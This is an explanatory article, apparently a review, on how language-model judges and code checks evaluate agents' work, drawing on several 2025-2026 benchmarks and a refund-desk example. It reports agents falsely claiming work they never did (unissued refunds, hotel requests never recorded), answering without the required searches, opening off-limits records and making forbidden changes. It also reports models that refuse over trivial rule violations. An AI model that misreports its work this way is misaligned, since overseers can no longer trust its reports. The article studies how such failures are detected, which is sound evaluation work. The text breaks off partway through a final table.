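Language models tend to be too lenient when they judge agents' work. Sun and colleagues had 27 models judge 1,019 runs in which agents operated computers or phones, after human annotators had established which runs succeeded. False passes outnumbered false fails three to one overall, and about two to one for the strongest judges. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge at 89.7 percent, still passed 11 percent of the failed runs. Among 284 hard cases, mostly ones on which the annotators had initially disagreed, it passed 30 percent of the failed runs.

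Judges rely heavily on the agent's account of its work. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions at each step. Removing both the reasoning and the actions changed 22.7 percent of verdicts, while removing only the reasoning changed 11.6 percent. Changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5 to 7 percent, no more than running the same judge again. Some of the text is therefore real evidence of what the agent did, but a confident false claim of success can also sway the judge.

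*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports the same imbalance: judges recognise correct work well and wrong work poorly. But in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges were stricter than human experts, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently. In RuVerBench, GPT-5.4 was strict about coding traces and lenient about research reports. So a developer can't correct for leniency with a fixed adjustment and has to measure both error rates on the cases at hand.

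Some judges read rules too literally. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) tested people and language models on decisions such as whether to buy flour that cost one cent more than a friend's limit. The models refused almost every time, however small the violation, while people were more flexible about smaller violations. The models were making decisions rather than judging someone else's work, but a judge with the same habit would reject a refund request that arrived one minute late. A company may want that strictness for payments. Where it doesn't want it, it should state in the criterion how large a violation to allow.

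A judge may be unable to detect errors caused by missing evidence. If the software passes on only the first page of the letter, the judge can't take into account the permission to travel on the second. The software should therefore include the page count with the text, and the criterion should require the complete letter. A judge can also miss evidence it was given. In RuVerBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had to check whether a report used only information from 2019 to 2023. It relied on the period named in the report and missed older material in the text.

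Language-model judges sometimes grade by what they learned in training instead of the reference they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and another answer to grade. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one and told the models to grade against it. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement matched what the judge had already learned, which suggests that the judge's prior knowledge caused the errors. More detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

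GPT-5 did much better in these tests, losing at most 2.8 points. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may still have the problem, but bases this on how GPT-5.2 handled other tasks with conflicting information, not on its verdicts as a judge. If a refund desk's policy differs from the usual one, a judge might apply a rule it learned elsewhere, such as another airline's seven-day deadline, instead of the company's 24 hours.

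### Consistency and validity

A judge is consistent if it returns the same verdict whenever it sees the same case, and valid if its verdicts depend on whether the work meets the criterion. Consistency is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed across eight runs for 97.2 percent of criteria. High consistency doesn't show that a judge is valid, since a judge that passed every refund would be 100 percent consistent.

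Repeating a check removes random errors and reinforces stable ones. If a judge is right with probability *p* each time, and its runs are independent, the majority of three verdicts is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

This gives 97 percent when *p* = 0.9 but only 22 percent when *p* = 0.3, so voting makes the result worse in the second case. Peng and colleagues found many cases like the second, with GPT-OSS-120B wrong in most of nine runs on about 20 percent of the coding criteria they tested.

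To test validity, a developer can change the evidence and see whether the verdict follows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, did this with scientific claims. Some of their edits changed only the wording or format, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made a claim go beyond its evidence, for instance by turning "may improve performance" into "substantially and consistently improves performance". Three people confirmed which edits mattered. The researchers then measured two quantities:

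- *S* is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- *R* is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes.

A valid judge needs a high value for both. Across seven judges, the averages were *S* = 0.945 and *R* = 0.319, so the judges ignored harmless edits but also missed about two thirds of the meaningful ones. They noticed edits that made a claim cover more situations more often than edits that made it more certain. The edits were deliberately small, and a judge might notice larger changes more reliably. The same test would work for the refund desk. If "I advise rest" becomes "she must not fly", the verdict on condition 4 should change from fail to pass.

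Some consistent judges respond to features that should not matter. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable verdicts, but these depended strongly on which answer came first.

Agreement between different model judges does not prove that their scores are valid. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges scored legal analyses of human rights cases. Their agreement on comprehensiveness was 0.41, compared with 0.09 among three human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average. The study shows that models can share a standard that people do not, but it can't show how good the judges were, because the humans agreed too little for their average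 to be a reliable reference.

Where people can settle the right answers, comparing verdicts with them is a direct test, but simple agreement can mislead. Among the 1,000 invented refunds in the first section, 900 were right, so a judge that passed all of them would agree with the truth 90 percent of the time. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

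Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side assigns a pass or a fail. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is zero.

### When the criteria are at fault

Even a perfect judge can't give a satisfactory verdict if two criteria contradict each other. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in the OpenAI Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Two rules contradict each other if, in some situation, both apply but no response can satisfy both.

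The VeriSpec method first divides the document into 405 rules, each with the conditions under which it applies and the behaviour it requires. It then groups related rules that have the same level of authority, since the document already gives priority to higher levels. Claude Opus 5 examines each of the 32 groups five times. To report a contradiction, the model must describe a concrete situation, explain why no response satisfies both rules, and show that no exception or example elsewhere in the document resolves the conflict.

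VeriSpec reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Using the same groups without requiring this evidence, the model reported 221, and the reviewers confirmed three. With the whole document in a single prompt, it reported 16, none of them real. Requiring a judge to justify its verdict removed most of the false alarms, but eight of the 13 reports were still wrong. The reviewers checked only the reported contradictions, so nobody knows how many the methods missed.

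In one confirmed case, a developer asks for only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", to be processed automatically. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, while another requires it to point out false premises. In another case, a user asks the model to add comments to faulty code and return only the code. The model must leave the existing code unchanged, but it must also return code that runs.

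The other three cases involve legally required omissions, fictional speeches and reassurance. The reassurance case is less convincing because one rule only permits the polite reassurance that the other forbids, so a model that withholds it breaks neither rule. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions.

A refund policy can contain the same kind of fault. Suppose one clause grants a refund whenever illness prevents travel, and another rules out all refunds in the last 24 hours before departure. If a customer falls ill the night before the flight, the judge's verdict will contradict one of the clauses whether it passes or fails the refund. Running the judge again or choosing a better model won't resolve the conflict. The company has to decide which clause takes precedence and write that into the policy.

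## Which errors each check catches

A check can catch an error only if the evidence it receives differs when the work is wrong. The table applies this to seven errors an agent could make at the refund desk. A lookup here can query the trace as well as a database.

| Error | Example | Lookup | Reasoning check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | The agent cites a booking number that does not exist | Catches it if the source is complete, because no record has that number | Usually misses it, because an invented number looks like a real one |
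| Wrong amount | The agent refunds 420 euros for a 390-euro flight | Catches it by comparing two numbers | Can catch it if both numbers are in the evidence |
| Forbidden change | The agent cancels a booking against the policy | Shows the change, but needs a rule or an answer key to show that it was wrong | Needs the policy and the facts, and often misses it even then |
| Missing change | The agent reports a refund that it never issued | Catches it, because there is no payment on record | Misses it if the judge reads only the message, but can catch it in the trace |
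| Unsupported inference | The agent writes "the doctor has forbidden her to fly" when the letter advises rest | Finds the letter but cannot tell what follows from it | Can catch it, though judges overlook small overstatements |
| Misapplied exception | The agent treats a mild cold as an illness that prevents travel | Settles only the parts that a record holds, such as the dates | Can catch it, but judges make many mistakes with exceptions |
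| Unchecked claim of absence | The agent says the airline has announced no cancellation, but never looked | Catches it in the trace, which contains no such search | Misses it if the judge reads only the answer |

How often the checks succeed in practice is a separate question. Several studies from 2026 ran both kinds of check on the same work.

### Four evaluators on the same 2,160 runs

Im compared ways of scoring customer-service agents on τ²-bench. Agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini worked through 50 airline tasks and 40 shop tasks. Each agent did every task three times under each of four conditions, one without gates and three with them, for a total of 2,160 runs. Four evaluators scored every run:

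- Final-state scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls and decides whether the agent succeeded.
- A second judge uses the same model and also reads the company's policy.
- A rule-based evaluator, which uses no language model, compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one. The run fails if only one of the two is true.

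The first judge scored each run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. But it agreed with final-state scoring on only 56.2 percent of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that final-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 that final-state scoring passed.

To find out which evaluator was right, two people independently labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the answer key or any evaluator's verdict. For each run, they decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. Im then weighted the 120 runs to represent all 2,160.

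The annotators' labels imply that the agent mishandled the request in about 43 percent of runs. Im also had two stronger models judge the 120 runs, and gave all the judges the full transcripts instead of the shortened ones used in the main experiment. The table shows how well each evaluator judged whether the agent handled the request correctly. The last two columns count the verdicts on 11 runs with a forbidden change and on 55 runs that the annotators found correct in every respect. Im reports errors as shares of all runs, converted here into false-pass and false-fail rates.

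| Evaluator | Agreement with people | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 89% | 2% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 89% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 77% | 9% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 79% | 8% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 30% | 23% | 6 | 11 |
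| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0% | 74% | 0 | 40 |
| Rule-based evaluator | 76.6% | 50% | 3% | 0 | 2 |
| Final-state scoring | 81.8% | 16% | 20% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the annotators little more often than an evaluator that passed every run, which would have agreed 56.8 percent of the time. Its verdicts were consistent mainly because it almost always passed the agent. In the main experiment, which used shortened transcripts, it passed all 11 forbidden changes.

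Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, but it still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 correct runs. A refund desk could not use such a judge to decide which refunds to issue. If 100 of 1,000 proposed refunds are wrong, a judge that rejects all of these and 73 percent of the correct ones will reject about 755, and only 13 percent of the rejections will be justified.

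Im concludes that the policy made the strongest judge stricter but no better at telling correct runs from incorrect ones. The study does not establish why. A long policy may give a judge many conditions on which to fail a run, including some that do not apply. The judge and the annotators may also have used different standards. The annotators had agreed to call a run compliant if it ended in a permitted state, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake on the way. A judge that read the policy literally could have failed the same run for that mistake.

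The judge was also too strict in *Reveree* (2026), a test of agents that reverse-engineer software. Code checks the stages that an agent completes by finding a piece of evidence. A judge checks the stages that require understanding, and it must cite a passage of the trace for every verdict. An expert found no errors in 60 verdicts by the code. The expert disagreed with the judge seven times, and in six of those cases the judge had failed a stage that the expert passed.

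### What the rule-based evaluator needs and misses

The rule-based evaluator caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it could not have missed any. Im counted a change as forbidden if the annotators rejected the agent's decision and the answer key called for no change, and the evaluator fails every run in which the agent makes a change that the answer key does not call for. Its agreement with the annotators across all the labelled runs is a fairer test. On that measure, it did significantly better than GPT-4.1 mini, but its small lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance.

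The evaluator has to know in advance whether a task calls for a change. In τ²-bench, the answer key provides this information. Im suggests that a company could instead specify, for each type of request, whether the agent should change anything. This would work for questions about baggage allowances, which should never alter a booking, but not for refund requests, which should be granted to some customers and refused to others. To know which outcome to expect, the company would first have to check the refund conditions, including the doctor's letter, so the rule-based evaluator would inherit the judge's errors.

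The rule-based evaluator also does not check the content of what the agent wrote to the database. If a customer is owed 390 euros and the agent pays 420, it passes the run. The annotators found 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database. The evaluator caught 24 of them: the 11 with forbidden changes and 13 in which a required change was missing. In 25 of the 29 runs it missed, the agent made a required change but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Final-state scoring caught 40 of the 53.

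Final-state scoring misses policy violations that leave the database in the right state. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on the same airline tasks, in which 8 to 17 percent of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

### How far Im's results carry

The agents in the study ran on models from April 2025, and newer agents may make different mistakes. All the judges came from OpenAI and used nearly the same prompt. The tasks covered two kinds of business, and without gates, forbidden changes occurred in 19.3 percent of airline runs but only 0.8 percent of shop runs.

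The labelled sample is also small. If the 11 cases are independent, six passes are compatible with a true rate between about 23 and 83 percent. Some cases may come from the same task, which could widen that range. The result supports the claim that a strong judge can miss forbidden changes, but it doesn't provide a precise estimate of how often.

The two annotators, Im and a colleague from the same company, found it hard to judge whether the agent had followed the policy. They at first agreed on 65 percent of runs. After clarifying the criterion and judging the runs again, they agreed on 74 percent, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.31. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. None of the evaluators matched the final labels better than a rule that called every run compliant, which would have been right 68.8 percent of the time. The study therefore cannot show which evaluator is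 best at detecting policy violations in general. The results on the other two questions are firmer, since they held up when Im left out every label that had needed discussion.

Im's study dates from November 2026. The other comparisons from that year test different kinds of work rather than repeating the study with newer agents.

### Errors that a screenshot does not show

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) compared code-based checks with a language-model judge on office and design work. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, which agents operate by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. For each program, an AI agent wrote a checker that reads the saved files and settings. The judge read the tested agent's reasoning and actions, chose the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined the screenshots from those steps, requesting more if needed.

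The code and the judge worked through the same list of conditions for each of 120 tasks. The code reached the same verdict as human annotators on 113 tasks, and the judge did so on 95. The gap was smaller on individual conditions, where the code agreed with the annotators 97.3 percent of the time and the judge agreed with them 92.2 percent of the time.

The judge's typical mistakes involved details that were tiny or out of view. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring cells but typed both words into one. The result looked almost right in the screenshot, but the code could read each cell's content. In another task, an error message and a missing output file showed that the agent had failed, but the judge saw only the visible part of the command-line window.

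The benchmark favours code because it contains only tasks that code can check completely. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that it could not. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may be unable to tell whether the arrow visibly connects two particular boxes. A judge that looks at the picture is better suited to checking that.

### When the code is wrong

The checkers' lead over the judge in OpenComputer also depended on repairs that a judge had helped to identify. Before the repairs, the checkers agreed with the annotators on about 85 percent of the 120 tasks, compared with 79 percent for the judge. To find faults in the checkers, the researchers ran an agent on 450 simpler tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checkers were at fault in 76 of them. An automated process repaired 68 of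 these, and the checkers' agreement with the annotators rose to 94 percent.

One of the faults occurred in a task where an agent had to import three images into darktable, a photo editor, tag them and give them star ratings. The agent did everything correctly, but the checker marked four of the ten conditions as failed, all of them about the tag. The checker searched for the tag in one database file, but darktable kept its tag definitions in another. The query produced an error, which the checker treated as proof that the tag did not exist. A checker that distinguished "no record found" from "source unavailable" would have returned "not established".

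Such faults are common in published tests. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks, including τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 runs (18.5 percent). The agents were based on only two models, so the rate may differ for others.

The code and the judges failed in different ways. Code rejected agents that had reached a valid result by an unexpected route, compared agents' work with faulty answer keys, and searched agents' messages for exact phrases when other wording would have been just as good. It could also pass an agent that had done nothing if an unchanged database counted as success. Judges credited agents with work they had not completed, or graded the final answer without checking the tool calls behind it. Judges' scores also varied, ranging from 57.9 to 76.8 percent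 across 23 evaluations of the same set-up on one benchmark.

### Missing and unwanted changes in ThinkingBox

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* begins with a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. A judge that reads only the reply could pass the run.

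ThinkingBox tests agents on 507 tasks of this kind, set in five invented businesses. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the records, so earlier runs cannot affect the result. For the hotel task, the program computes a hash (a short code derived from all the data) for the agent's final database and for the expected one. If the hashes differ, the run fails. This comparison catches an agent that forgets the request, adds it to the wrong booking or changes something else. It does not show which of these errors occurred, so a developer has to inspect the records.

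The database cannot show whether the agent warned the traveller that a quiet room depends on availability. Because an agent can phrase that warning in many ways, a judge reads the reply and answers one yes-or-no question about it. According to Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, only 30 of the 507 tasks need any judgement of the reply. A run passes only if it passes every check. If each check *c* returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the verdict is the product

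*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ.

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so a well-written reply cannot make up for a missing record.

The tests do not require the agent to take its steps in a set order. An agent can look at the support ticket before the booking, or repeat a query after a temporary error, and still pass. This avoids one of the faults that Vaghasiya and colleagues found in other benchmarks.

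Many failed runs ended normally after the agent made a change that the software accepted, so a successful tool call does not prove that the agent finished the task. One successful run is also weak evidence that the next will succeed. Claude Opus 5, the best of 18 models, succeeded in 66.5 percent of single attempts but succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5 percent of the tasks.

Microsoft also sorted the failed runs of 12 mostly older models by their main cause:

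| Main cause of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A tool error or unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover | 77.5% |
| A wrong change to the records | 12.1% |
| An incomplete, contradictory or premature reply | 7.9% |
| No attempt at the required change | 2.5% |

Most failures in this sample were errors in the agent's use of tools and records, which lookups catch well. These errors were the majority partly because few of the test's tasks check the wording of the reply, so a poor reply seldom counts as a failure.

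### Unchecked claims in GroundEval

An agent can also give an answer without evidence for it. For example, it may correctly say that the airline has announced no cancellation without having checked. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests for this by comparing the agent's trace with a written specification of the sources it must search and those it may use. Ordinary code makes the comparison, so the same trace always gets the same score.

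Flynt applied the method to a simulated company with 72 people and 22,530 recorded events, using an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 96 questions fall into three groups, called tracks.

Questions in the Silence track are about whether something happened, and an agent may answer "no" only after searching the places where a record would be. One question was whether someone had created a certain page involving an employee named Jamie on 2 March. The page existed, but the agent said it didn't, without ever opening it. Checking the trace catches a "no" given without the required search, even when that answer happens to be right, so the evidence path counts for 70 percent of the score on this track and the answer for 30 percent.

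Questions in the Perspective track are about what a particular person could have known on a particular date. One asked whether Patty, who worked in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The agent answered yes, because all three had attended another meeting together. The correct answer was "no", because the discussion was recorded in a transcript that human resources staff could not open. The agent had also opened transcripts that were off limits for the question, and the code counted seven violations. The "no" depends on a debatable definition of what someone could have known, since a person can hear about a discussion without reading its transcript. The code can apply this definition reliably but cannot test whether it is sensible.

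In the Counterfactual track, the agent must decide whether one event would have happened without another. One question was whether employees would still have written a summary of some outside contacts if their colleagues had not opened an incident report. The agent found the report, which listed a message thread connecting the two events, but did not open the thread. It concluded that the events were unrelated because they dealt with different technical subjects. Code can check such an answer only because the simulation's designer specified in advance which kinds of event cause which others. Real companies rarely have records of what caused what, so they would usually need a language-model judge or a person to assess a causal claim.

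Flynt also gave the answer about Jamie's page to two language-model judges. Kimi-K2.6 scored it 0.9 out of 1 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85, and Kimi praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date. The judges were given only the question and the agent's written answer, without the trace or the correct answer, so they could not detect that the agent had skipped the page. The example shows the danger of judging an answer without its evidence, but it does not show how well the same models would have done with the trace.

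*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that use tools to look for missing evidence before they decide. Such a judge could have searched for the page, which would have turned part of its task into a record lookup.

GroundEval's overall scores warrant caution because the agent did worse with access to the company's records than without it. Its average answer score was 0.36 with access and 0.49 without on the Silence track, and 0.06 with access and 0.22 without on the Counterfactual track. The records may have misled the agent, but the questions or the scoring may also be flawed. Flynt does not compare the scores with human verdicts, which could have helped show which explanation is right.

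### Why code and judge agreed in TimeWarp

In *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), code and a language-model judge agreed on 99.87 percent of cases, far more than in the studies by Im or Wei and colleagues. The benchmark tests whether agents can use websites whose design changes. It has 231 tasks on imitation encyclopedia, news and shopping sites, each in six versions that resemble different periods of the web. The researchers scored runs by an agent based on GPT-5, once with code and once with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

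The agreement is high partly because the agent rarely failed. It had step-by-step plans that people had corrected, and it succeeded in 757 of 768 runs, so a judge that passed every run would have been right 98.6 percent of the time. The agreement is still better than chance. If the comparison covered all 768 runs, 99.87 percent agreement means the two methods disagreed on one run, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.95. But only about 11 runs had failed, so the result is little evidence of how well either method detects errors.

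The judge also had a much easier task than the one in Im's study, which had no answer key and had to work out what the agent should have done. This judge received the correct answer along with the agent's answer and only had to decide whether they meant the same thing, which is the comparison step of a lookup. A typical question asks how many sound bars the shop sells for under 150 dollars. The correct answer is "Two", so if the agent writes "2", the judge only has to recognise that the numbers are the same.

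Code can also check short, unambiguous answers well. It could score all but two of the 231 tasks, and those two required subjective judgement. The researchers tested the code more carefully than many benchmark designers do. They ran each task's scoring rules on correct answers in different wordings and on wrong answers that were nearly right, and they had a language model look for wrong answers that the rules would accept. In the process they found and corrected five mistakes in the answer key.

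When people reviewed 200 randomly chosen runs, they agreed with the judge 98.5 percent of the time. In a separate set of test answers, the judge made one notable mistake. An agent had to order three products and report their confirmation codes, and the judge rejected a correct list because the codes were in a different order.

The shop issues a confirmation code only after the agent has completed the order, so an agent that falsely claims to have bought something has no code to report. Even a judge that reads only the final message can then detect a missing purchase, if it has the correct code. A refund desk could detect false claims of refunds in a similar way by having the payment system issue a reference number for every refund and requiring the agent to quote it. A program would still have to look up the number, because the judge could not distinguish a real one from an invented one.

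## Ways to arrange the two checks

A refund for illness needs both checks, because the booking record can confirm the amount but someone has to read the letter to judge the rest. The developer has to decide which check runs first, whether one check receives the other's result, and which one determines the final verdict. These choices can matter more than the choice of model. In the main experiment below, GPT-5.1 with one lookup tool wrongly flagged 47 percent of good items in one arrangement and 4 percent in another, while replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed either figure by only a few percentage points.

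### Four arrangements at the refund desk

For example, the agent proposes to refund Ms Keller 420 euros. She paid 390 euros 26 hours ago for a flight that is still on schedule. In a letter, her doctor diagnosed sinusitis and advised rest.

With an optional lookup, the judge receives the proposal, the policy, the letter and a tool for querying the booking database, and it decides whether and when to use the tool. If it looks up the price paid, it can detect that the amount is wrong. But it may also approve the 420 euros based on the letter alone, without checking the booking. The advantage of this arrangement is that the judge can run lookups no developer planned for, such as checking a second passenger mentioned in the letter.

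With an automatic lookup, software runs the same queries for every proposal and puts the results into the judge's prompt: 390 euros paid, 26 hours since booking, flight on schedule. The judge can no longer skip the lookup, but it still gives the only verdict. It might miss the difference between 420 and 390, or treat the extra 30 euros as a fee.

In a cascade, the lookup runs first and the judge reviews only the cases that remain unclear. The proposal for 420 euros fails at once. A proposal to refund the exact price due to a customer who booked three hours ago passes at once, because the records settle the case. If the agent resubmits Ms Keller's refund at 390 euros, the records confirm the amount and rule out two of the three grounds but don't cover her health, so the case goes to the judge. The judge never reviews cases the lookup has settled, which is a weakness when the record is wrong.

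In a split, the developer assigns each criterion to one check, and ordinary code checks that all of them are met. For a refund on grounds of illness, a lookup checks the amount and the judge checks the letter. The 420-euro refund fails whatever the judge's verdict on the letter, and the 390-euro refund passes only if the judge accepts the letter. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, described earlier, combines its checks this way.

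In the refund desk example, a cascade and a split look alike because both send the letter to the judge. The difference is clearer when checking a list of references. In a cascade, both checks test whether a reference is genuine, first with a database lookup and then, in doubtful cases, with a model. In a split, the database lookup determines whether the publication exists, and the judge determines whether it supports the claim.

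The arrangement also determines how errors add up. In a cascade, a wrong item can slip past the lookup or past the judge:

false-pass rate = *p*₁ + *u* × *p*₂.

Together, the two checks pass a share *p*₁ + *u* × *p*₂ of wrong items, where *p*₁ is the share that the lookup passes, *u* is the share that it leaves open, and *p*₂ is the share of those open items that the judge passes. If the lookup passes 1 percent of wrong refunds and leaves 30 percent open, and the judge passes 20 percent of those left open, then 7 percent of wrong refunds pass in total. The same formula works for false fails, so a weak judge causes fewer errors of either kind when it sees fewer cases.

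In a split, each extra criterion adds another chance of rejecting good work. If three lookups each wrongly reject 1 percent of good refunds, the judge wrongly rejects 7 percent, and their errors are independent, the split wrongly rejects 1 − 0.99³ × 0.93, or about 10 percent, of good refunds.

### One tool in three arrangements

Kim and colleagues compared three of these arrangements on HALLMARK, their benchmark of citation records. Each record lists a publication's title, authors, year and venue, often with a digital identifier. The main comparison uses 1,119 references, 513 good and 606 faulty. The good ones come mostly from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The faults range from an identifier that leads nowhere to a title with one word changed, such as "Attention Is All You Want".

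The benchmark tests only whether a record correctly describes a real publication, not whether the publication supports the sentence that cites it. It favours lookups because a database can in principle answer every question in it.

The lookup tool, bibtex-updater, searches several publication databases without using a language model. It picks the record that best matches the title and authors, then compares the remaining fields. When it finds no record to back a reference, it leaves the reference undecided, which happened in 14 percent of cases. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1 and the tool, separately and together.

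| Arrangement | Detection rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without a lookup | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| Lookup tool without a model | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Optional lookup | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| Automatic lookup | 84.3% | 14.4% |
| Cascade | 97.4% | 3.9% |

The tool's own rates count undecided references as passes. With the automatic lookup, GPT-5.1 gave no verdict on 7 percent of references, and its rates exclude them.

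The optional lookup raised detection, but GPT-5.1 still wrongly flagged good references as often as before. The harm was clearer with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrongly flagged 12.7 percent of good references without tools in the researchers' May run and 43.1 percent with the optional lookup. The problem was how the models interpreted the results, not simply a failure to use the tool. The prompt told them to use it for almost every reference, and GPT-5.1 averaged two model calls per reference, about what one lookup and a verdict require.

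The automatic lookup produced far fewer false alarms, but it did worse than a rule that uses no model and flags every reference the tool rejects or leaves undecided. That rule has a detection rate of 98.7 percent and a false-fail rate of 14.0 percent. Adding GPT-5.1 to read the tool's output lowered the detection rate by 14 percentage points and did not prevent any good references from being wrongly flagged.

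### The damage done by one missing record

Kim and colleagues attribute the optional lookup's false alarms to flagging a reference as soon as one database returns no match. None of the databases is complete, so a single missing record is weak evidence against a reference.

To measure what this habit costs, the researchers took the model out. They searched three databases for each of the 1,119 references, counted a sufficiently similar title as a match, and applied three different rules to the same search results:

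| Rule: flag the reference if | Detection rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| any of the three databases lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| at least two lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The rules differ so much because a real paper is far more likely to be missing from at least one database than from all of them. If each of three databases independently lacks 35 percent of real papers, the chance that at least one lacks a given paper is 1 − 0.65³, or 73 percent, but the chance that all three lack it is 0.35³, or 4 percent. Under the strictest rule, each added database therefore leads to more wrong verdicts on good references.

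Flagging a reference only when all three databases lack its title catches just a quarter of the faulty references. Most of the others cite a title that exists, or nearly exists, with the wrong authors, venue or year. To catch those, a checker has to look for contradictions between the reference and the record it finds. By doing this, bibtex-updater detects 82.0 percent of faulty references with about as few false alarms as the most lenient rule.

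The experiment shows that the habit could cause this much damage, not that it caused all of it. The title comparison is only a proxy for how the models read the search results, so Kim and colleagues rely on the order of the three rules and not on the exact rates. Bibtex-updater also gives the model one combined status instead of a separate answer from each database. A model that flagged every reference without a clean status would have wrongly flagged about 14 percent of good ones, not 47 percent. Something else must account for the difference, perhaps lookups that failed during the run or a model that overruled the tool. The prompt invited the model to overrule the tool by describing it as evidence and not an oracle.

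### Where the cascade's accuracy came from

In the cascade, bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 references without the model, flagging 384 and passing 498. It sent the other 237 to the model, which could make up to five tool calls for each one. The cascade therefore includes an optional lookup, but only for about a fifth of the references.

The published counts suggest that the model contributed almost nothing to this result. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the cascade missed six faulty references in total, so at least 492 of the 498 references that the tool passed were good. That leaves at most 21 good references among those it flagged or sent to the model, so at least 216 of the 237 unclear cases were faulty. Flagging all 237 without using a model would have caught at least 600 of the 606 faulty references and wrongly flagged at most 21 good ones. The cascade with GPT-5.1 caught 590 and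 wrongly flagged 20. GPT-5.1 passed 11 of the unclear references, and at least ten of those were faulty.

The model mattered more in a test on biomedical references, where bibtex-updater left 71 percent of the good references undecided, partly because it expects full author names and biomedical records often give initials. When Kim and colleagues sent the undecided cases to Sonnet 4.6, the cascade decided nearly all of them. The detection rate was 97.5 percent, and the false-fail rate rose from 11.2 to 18.9 percent. That increase corresponds to roughly a dozen false alarms among the about 108 good references that had been undecided, so the model cleared most of those references. A cascade has more need of a capable judge when its first check leaves many good items undecided.

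Kim and colleagues developed the tool alongside the benchmark, and the benchmark's error categories partly match the tool's steps. They therefore treat the cascade's results as an upper bound and leave the tool out of their ranking. When they rechecked the benchmark's labels, they found 52 real papers wrongly marked as faulty. The tool had passed 40 of them, which suggests that it does not merely reproduce the labels.

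The arrangements ranked in the same order on a second set of 831 references, where GPT-5.1's false-fail rate was 35.6 percent with the optional lookup, 25.6 percent with the automatic one and 5.8 percent in the cascade. The gap between the optional and automatic lookups shrank from 33 points on the first set to ten on the second, so its size is uncertain. The gap between the automatic lookup and the cascade grew from 10.5 points to 19.8.

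The ranking also depends on what counts as a faulty reference. Four of the benchmark's 14 error types describe a real work with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. If a conference considers flags on those to be false accusations, bibtex-updater alone ranks ahead of the cascade.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 references

More than half of the references in the benchmark are faulty, and 97 percent of the flags from the Sonnet 4.6 cascade were correct. In real submissions, faulty references are much rarer. Suppose a conference checks 10,000 references, of which 200 are faulty. Applying the measured rates gives:

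| Arrangement | Faulty references caught (of 200) | Good references flagged (of 9,800) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
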